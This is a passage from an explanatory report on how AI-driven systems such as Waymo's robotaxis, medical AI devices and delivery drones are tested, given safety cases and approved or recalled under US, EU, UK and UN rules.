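Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case comes from a Reuters report quoted by The Autopian, and NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* describes the Austin videos. Koopman considers the recall's explanation incompatible with many of the videos. He may overstate this a little, since the filing also covers cars that were only slowing down, and the fix included other improvements around school buses. But a new priority doesn't help a car that can't detect the lights, so even if Waymo completely fixed the stated cause, its cars could still pass buses for other reasons.

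Engineers can measure how much of a problem a cause explains by replaying the failures with one thing changed. They run each of the 12 cited cases on the faulty version to confirm that it fails again, then rerun it with only the new priority added. If all 12 cars now wait, the stated cause explains every failure. If only 7 wait, the team should look for what caused the other 5 failures before it announces a repair.

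Passing the recorded cases is still only weak evidence that a repair works, because the engineers used those cases to build it. They also need to test variations. For a school bus, they can change the make of bus, the pattern of its lights, the number of lanes, the direction of approach, the length of the wait, and the traffic behind the car. Some variants should have no active signals, because a repair that makes the car wait behind every parked, empty bus has introduced a new regression.

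Waymo did some of this in December 2025. Ekbatani reports that it brought two cars to a car park in Austin for a four-hour test with seven buses from different manufacturers, which the district supplied. Two or three more violations followed the test. The test varied the buses, but a car park has no side streets, oncoming traffic or children crossing. Waymo described the work as collecting data on light patterns. If its engineers used those data to improve the software, they couldn't also use them as an independent test of the improved software.

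A team can check whether a repair fixed the underlying cause by testing it on footage from a place it didn't use to develop the repair. For example, it could develop the repair with footage from Austin alone and not open the Atlanta footage until the repair is finished. If the software then passes every Austin case, 99% of the variants and 98% of the Atlanta cases, the repair has probably fixed the cause. If it passes only 80% of the Atlanta cases, the repair is probably too specific to Austin's streets and buses. If the team then revises the software, it needs footage from another city for the next test.

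A company can keep its cars away from a situation until the repair has passed such tests. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs, and Waymo declined. Koopman argued that stopped school buses should be outside the cars' operating domain until Waymo had proved the fix. He also suggested treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The cars would sometimes wait needlessly under this rule, but it would have kept the car stopped on 12 January, because the car would not have needed to ask anything. Waymo did remove freeways from the domain in November 2026, after its cars had again entered closed lanes despite a recall meant to prevent it.

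### Approving medical updates in advance

NHTSA doesn't approve vehicle systems before they go on the road, so Waymo could install the August release without any outside check. US rules for medical devices are stricter. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which can take months. This requirement discourages harmful updates but also delays repairs to a model that is already making mistakes.

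A predetermined change control plan is the FDA's way around this. The manufacturer describes its intended changes when it first applies, and can then make them without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
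- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes could affect one another

Suppose the maker of an eye-screening tool wants to support another camera. Its plan might require the updated tool to reach a sensitivity of at least 87% and a specificity of at least 90% on 600 new patients photographed with that camera. If the tool meets both targets, the maker can release the update; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The maker can't use the same plan to start screening for glaucoma, because that would change the tool's purpose.

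An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later singled it out for including a plan for future modifications.

Such a plan can only catch faults that its tests cover. If Waymo had worked under one that listed "better prediction of other road users" and tested only the predictions, the August release would have passed. The requirement to assess how changes interact is meant to prevent that, but it works only if the manufacturer thinks of the interaction beforehand. A plan also can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, such as an urgent repair for an unexpected failure.

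A series of approved updates can also make a device worse. Suppose a rule allows each update to lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.02 from the previous version. A model that starts at 0.90 could fall to 0.80 after five updates without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated it for medical software in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In the simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules, but rules that limited the number of bad approvals over the whole series controlled it and still let most good updates through. A simple safeguard is to compare each update with the original version as well as the latest one.

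Testing many versions raises the chance of a false positive, as repeated checks during a trial run do. If 20 versions are all no better than the current one, the chance that at least one appears better is 64%. Reusing the same test patients raises the risk further, because developers gradually learn what scores well on those patients. Using new patients for each test reduces the risk, but it is expensive when the disease is rare.

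Recalls give some idea of how often authorised devices go wrong. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls.

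The researchers suggest that early clinical testing would prevent some of these recalls, which is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Large companies sell more units and have better systems for collecting complaints, so they may detect more faults. Many of the devices were also new, so any later recalls hadn't happened yet. The study counts recalls rather than updates, so it can't show how many of the faults were regressions. Some regressions will never lead to a recall. If an update makes a model miss one more tumour in every hundred, each missed tumour will look like an ordinary mistake, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the update.

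## What must a developer show before wide deployment?

After simulations, track tests and trial runs, a developer still has to show why the results justify putting thousands of cars on the road. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Some laws require a safety case before a system enters service, while others require very little until something goes wrong.

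### How a safety case works

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for Dstl that build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car keeps a safe distance from cyclists". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as the results of 500 track runs. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so developers break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

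Whenever a developer splits a claim into smaller ones, they also need a side claim that the smaller claims are enough to support the original. If a developer splits the cyclist claim into one for day and one for night, the side claim is that nothing important falls between them, which may be false because of dusk. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real safety case has to justify them.

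A defeater is a reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a track run in which the car clipped a cyclist. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. If every cyclist in 500 track runs wore a bright jacket, the claim may still be true, but the runs are poor evidence about cyclists in dark clothes. Other doubts come from hazards that the safety case omits or from its writers' bias. One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. Nobody has a settled method for turning the remaining doubts into a number, so the final verdict is often a word such as "adequate".

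### A short safety case for closed freeway lanes

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its car will not enter a closed freeway lane. No amount of testing can show that it never will, so the developer instead claims that, on the freeways in its operating domain, the car enters fewer than one in 5,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. The developer argues that the car stays out if its map shows the closure, or if it recognises the closure on arrival and then decides correctly.

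| Step | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | The map shows at least 80% of closures before the car arrives | Comparison with road authorities' records and with closures the fleet found | Crews start early, or close a lane after a crash |
| Recognition (most at risk from new conditions) | The car misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 closures | Recordings held back from training, some from another city; staged closures on a track | Crews arrange cones, signs and lorries in ways the tests didn't include |
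| Decision | After recognising a closure, the car enters fewer than 1 time in 10,000 | Simulations of the complete software with other hazards nearby | A hazard missing from the simulations outweighs the closure |
| Upkeep | The other three claims stay true after release | Regression tests on every version; a count of entries per closure | Nobody notices some of the entries |

If the car always avoids closures on its map, its entry rate is roughly the share of closures missing from the map, multiplied by the chance of a failure in recognition or decision:

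0.2 × (1/2,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300

The top claim holds by a wide margin. But if 2% of closures have an unfamiliar layout and the car misses one in five of those, the entry rate rises to about 1 in 1,100 and the claim fails.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that closures missing from the map are no harder to recognise than the rest. A crew that closes a lane after a crash may not have had time to report the closure or set out the cones in the usual way. If all the unfamiliar layouts are also missing from the map, the rate is about 1 in 240. Even if all the original test results were correct, they would not support the claim, because the side claim that the tested closures represent those on the road was false.

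Real incidents can show that such a claim is wrong. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eleven times in about six weeks in autumn 2026. That would count against a limit of one entry per 5,000 closures unless the fleet had encountered more than 55,000 closures, and Waymo has not published how many it encountered.

Developers can easily forget the decision step. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through a similar argument for a driverless lorry that leaves its operating domain, for instance in heavy snow. Their starting template included claims that the lorry measures the conditions correctly and recognises that it has left the domain, but no claim that it then stops safely. They added one, and they treat such an omission as a sign that the template needs repair. A safety case without that step could have left out the San Antonio failure,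 in which a car detected floodwater and drove into it.

Loba and colleagues also attach a measurable indicator to a claim, such as the share of heavy snowfalls that the lorry fails to detect. If the indicator passes its limit after release, engineers look for the cause and may change the lorry, its operating domain or the argument. To apply this to closed lanes, the developer would need an outside record of closures, because a car won't log a closure it misses.

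Separate claims for recognition and decision also assume that the software has separate parts, but some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task. At a UN working group in October 2026, Japan raised the difficulty of tracing how such a model reaches a decision and of reproducing its failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The developer of such a car would have to support both claims together, by testing what the car does at whole closures.

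### What the standards ask about unknown situations

Under ISO 21448, developers choose and justify their own limit on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. To show that a car meets the limit in the closed-lane case, they have to estimate both how often it fails on tested layouts and how often it will encounter untested ones.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case but sets no pass mark or fixed list of road tests. It gives developers long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider. Under the standard, the first version of the case is expected to contain some wrong assumptions, so developers have to choose indicators, like those Loba and colleagues use, that will expose those assumptions after release.

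ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats the safety argument as something to maintain throughout the system's life and, as Loba and colleagues point out, calls for identifying operating conditions that might invalidate the argument. For example, a developer might state that the recognition claim no longer holds if a state adopts a different kind of cone.

AMLAS, from the University of York, deals only with machine-learned parts, such as the software that recognises closures. It takes developers through six stages, from setting safety requirements to deployment, and each stage contributes a piece of the argument. Developers must show that their data cover the operating domain and that the model passes tests on data its builders have not seen. This is a good way to find gaps in the coverage of conditions somebody has described, but it is less help with other conditions,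 because a team can't check its data for a category it hasn't listed.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, sets the most direct requirement about novelty. One of its objectives is that a system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training inputs. A car could meet this objective by slowing down and keeping out of a lane whenever it can't interpret the cones, although that again depends on a monitor that detects the problem. The club acknowledges that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

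### Cars: approval beforehand or recall afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none includes a test of how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle and seek a recall once it is on the road. The agency has long invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but it doesn't require or approve them. Companies have tended to give general descriptions of their products in them, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

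NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles but withdrew it in 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. It is now updating its 2017 guidance. The new guidance will also be voluntary, and its planned topics include safety cases and roadworks. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

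NHTSA has taken a firmer line on failures. In a letter of 8 July 2026, it told developers that driverless cars were driving into emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). This matters for a safety case because a developer can't reasonably argue that traffic cones were unforeseeable, as it could with a freak event.

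California requires permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing and for commercial service. Since April 2026, its rules have also required a safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 elements, including remote assistance, incident response and testing. A company's description of its testing "may include" how the tests cover unknown unsafe scenarios. The company could apparently leave this out, because the article uses "shall include" for remote assistance and incident response.

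Companies describe their evidence to the California DMV but don't have to submit all of it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the full evidence can be highly technical and very long, and that no single safety standard exists for these systems. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must also name any conditions in which its cars can't drive reliably, such as fog or construction zones, and describe what the cars do there, before it can enter commercial service. This requirement covers only weaknesses that the company knows about and admits. For example, a company would have no reason to list construction zones if it believed its latest update had fixed its cars' problems with them.

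The rules also require a company to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 miles of each for heavy lorries, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Only the driverless miles show how the software performs alone. By the rule of three, if a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 60 per million miles, which is 20 times the human rate in Michigan. Testing over that distance can therefore reveal a very unsafe car, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

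Some of the new requirements could help in situations that nobody foresaw. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one caller waited 53 minutes. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require government authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The car must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. The Act also makes it a crime for an authorised company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 companies depend on test and pilot arrangements.

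The European Union already approves driving systems before sale. An approval authority, or a technical service it appoints, audits the manufacturer's safety argument and runs its own tests. The EU also limits most fully automated models to 1,500 new registrations a year, according to a Commission text on the Norwegian site Europalov. It plans to lift this limit first for cars that park themselves.

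Two sets of UN rules will bring other countries closer to this approach. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules require audited safety management, credible simulation tools, monitoring after release and performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. According to a UN meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, they rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

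The EU and countries including the United States, China and the United Kingdom adopted the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each must still put it into its own law, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Under the other set of rules, UN Regulation 185, participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months from 30 July to object to it, according to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

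The rules still have gaps. In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Experts have also debated whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft's list of behaviours does include those of animals.

### Medical devices, drones, warehouse machines and ordering software

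Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't always require a new clinical trial. The eye-screening tool IDx-DR was a new type of device with no predecessor to compare with, so it went through a different process, supported by its clinical trial. A manufacturer may also agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes to a device.

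US law does not require FDA clearance for some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its advice themselves. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance. Clearance does not guarantee that a model will perform well in a new hospital unless the evidence came from similar hospitals.

In the EU, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The notified body mainly examines the manufacturer's clinical evidence and quality procedures. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including using data that suit the intended setting and patients, and making the system resilient to errors. Those duties would be directly relevant to the problem of moving a system between hospitals, but they don't apply yet. The National Law Review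 reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

US federal law requires more checks before use for delivery drones than for driverless cars. The FAA reviews the company's operation and its aircraft, and Amazon needed FAA approval to change the MK30's altitude system. Approval doesn't remove every risk in a new setting. In Tolleson, two approved drones hit a crane that had gone up after the morning's rooftop scan. The scan was the part that failed, and a safety case that covered only the aircraft would have left it out.

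No US federal agency approves warehouse robots before use, although employers have a general duty to keep workplaces safe. In the EU, manufacturers assess most machines themselves. From January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when a self-evolving, machine-learned system performs a safety function. A robot that plans its route with a learned model but relies on an ordinary laser scanner for its emergency stop would probably not need this assessment.

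Ordering software usually doesn't have to pass any test before it is deployed. A retailer can buy the software and let it place orders the same day. The retailer has a reason to test it first, because it bears much of the cost of a bad order, but its suppliers have no say in whether it does, even though the bullwhip effect may harm them more.

### Who should do the testing?

Developers have a good case for doing most of the testing themselves. They hold the logs, know how the software works and can test every version, whereas an outside team may need months to evaluate one. Waymo also has an injury-crash record covering more than 270 million miles, and few outside tests could produce evidence on that scale. The Michigan researchers, for instance, ran a Tesla on a track ten times, which was too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four.

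But a company builds such a record only after deployment, and most of it comes from ordinary conditions and older software. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because companies don't publish some important figures, such as how often their cars need remote assistance.

Bills in Congress have intensified the dispute. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would set national safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill containing the first federal framework for driverless lorries, according to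 Holland & Knight (2026). Marquette's *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (2026) reports that an advocate for small haulage firms worried the bill would let manufacturers certify themselves.

The best evidence for outside testing comes from medicine, where University of Michigan researchers showed that Epic's first sepsis model performed far worse than the company had reported. In driving, Austin's school district used its own bus cameras to find Waymo's violations, and the Michigan driving researchers found a roundabout failure in Autoware that its developers then fixed. Those researchers didn't need a company's permission because Autoware is open-source. A commercial developer would have to give testers access, and California's DMV has already had to promise confidentiality terms for any outside experts who review safety cases.

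An outside review is also weaker than an outside test, because a reviewer who reads only the developer's safety case may miss what it leaves out. Loba and colleagues warn that when a team gathers evidence before writing its argument, it tends to build the argument around whatever evidence it has. A team with thousands of recordings of neat, well-lit closures will find it easy to write a convincing case that covers only closures like those.

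In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. The review also criticised the independent adviser for failing to challenge the work properly. A developer that argues mainly from its fleet's good record risks the same mistake, and hiring an outside reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent it.

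A small outside test can add something that the developer's data lack. Suppose the car in the closed-lane example misses one in five unfamiliar layouts. If outside testers stage 20 layouts that the developer has never seen, the car has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of recognising them all. The test would therefore almost certainly expose the weakness, provided that the layouts are as unfamiliar to the car as those it will encounter on the road. A perfect score would still leave an upper bound of 14% on the miss rate, so the developer would need thousands of its own recordings to support a claimed miss rate of one in 2,000.
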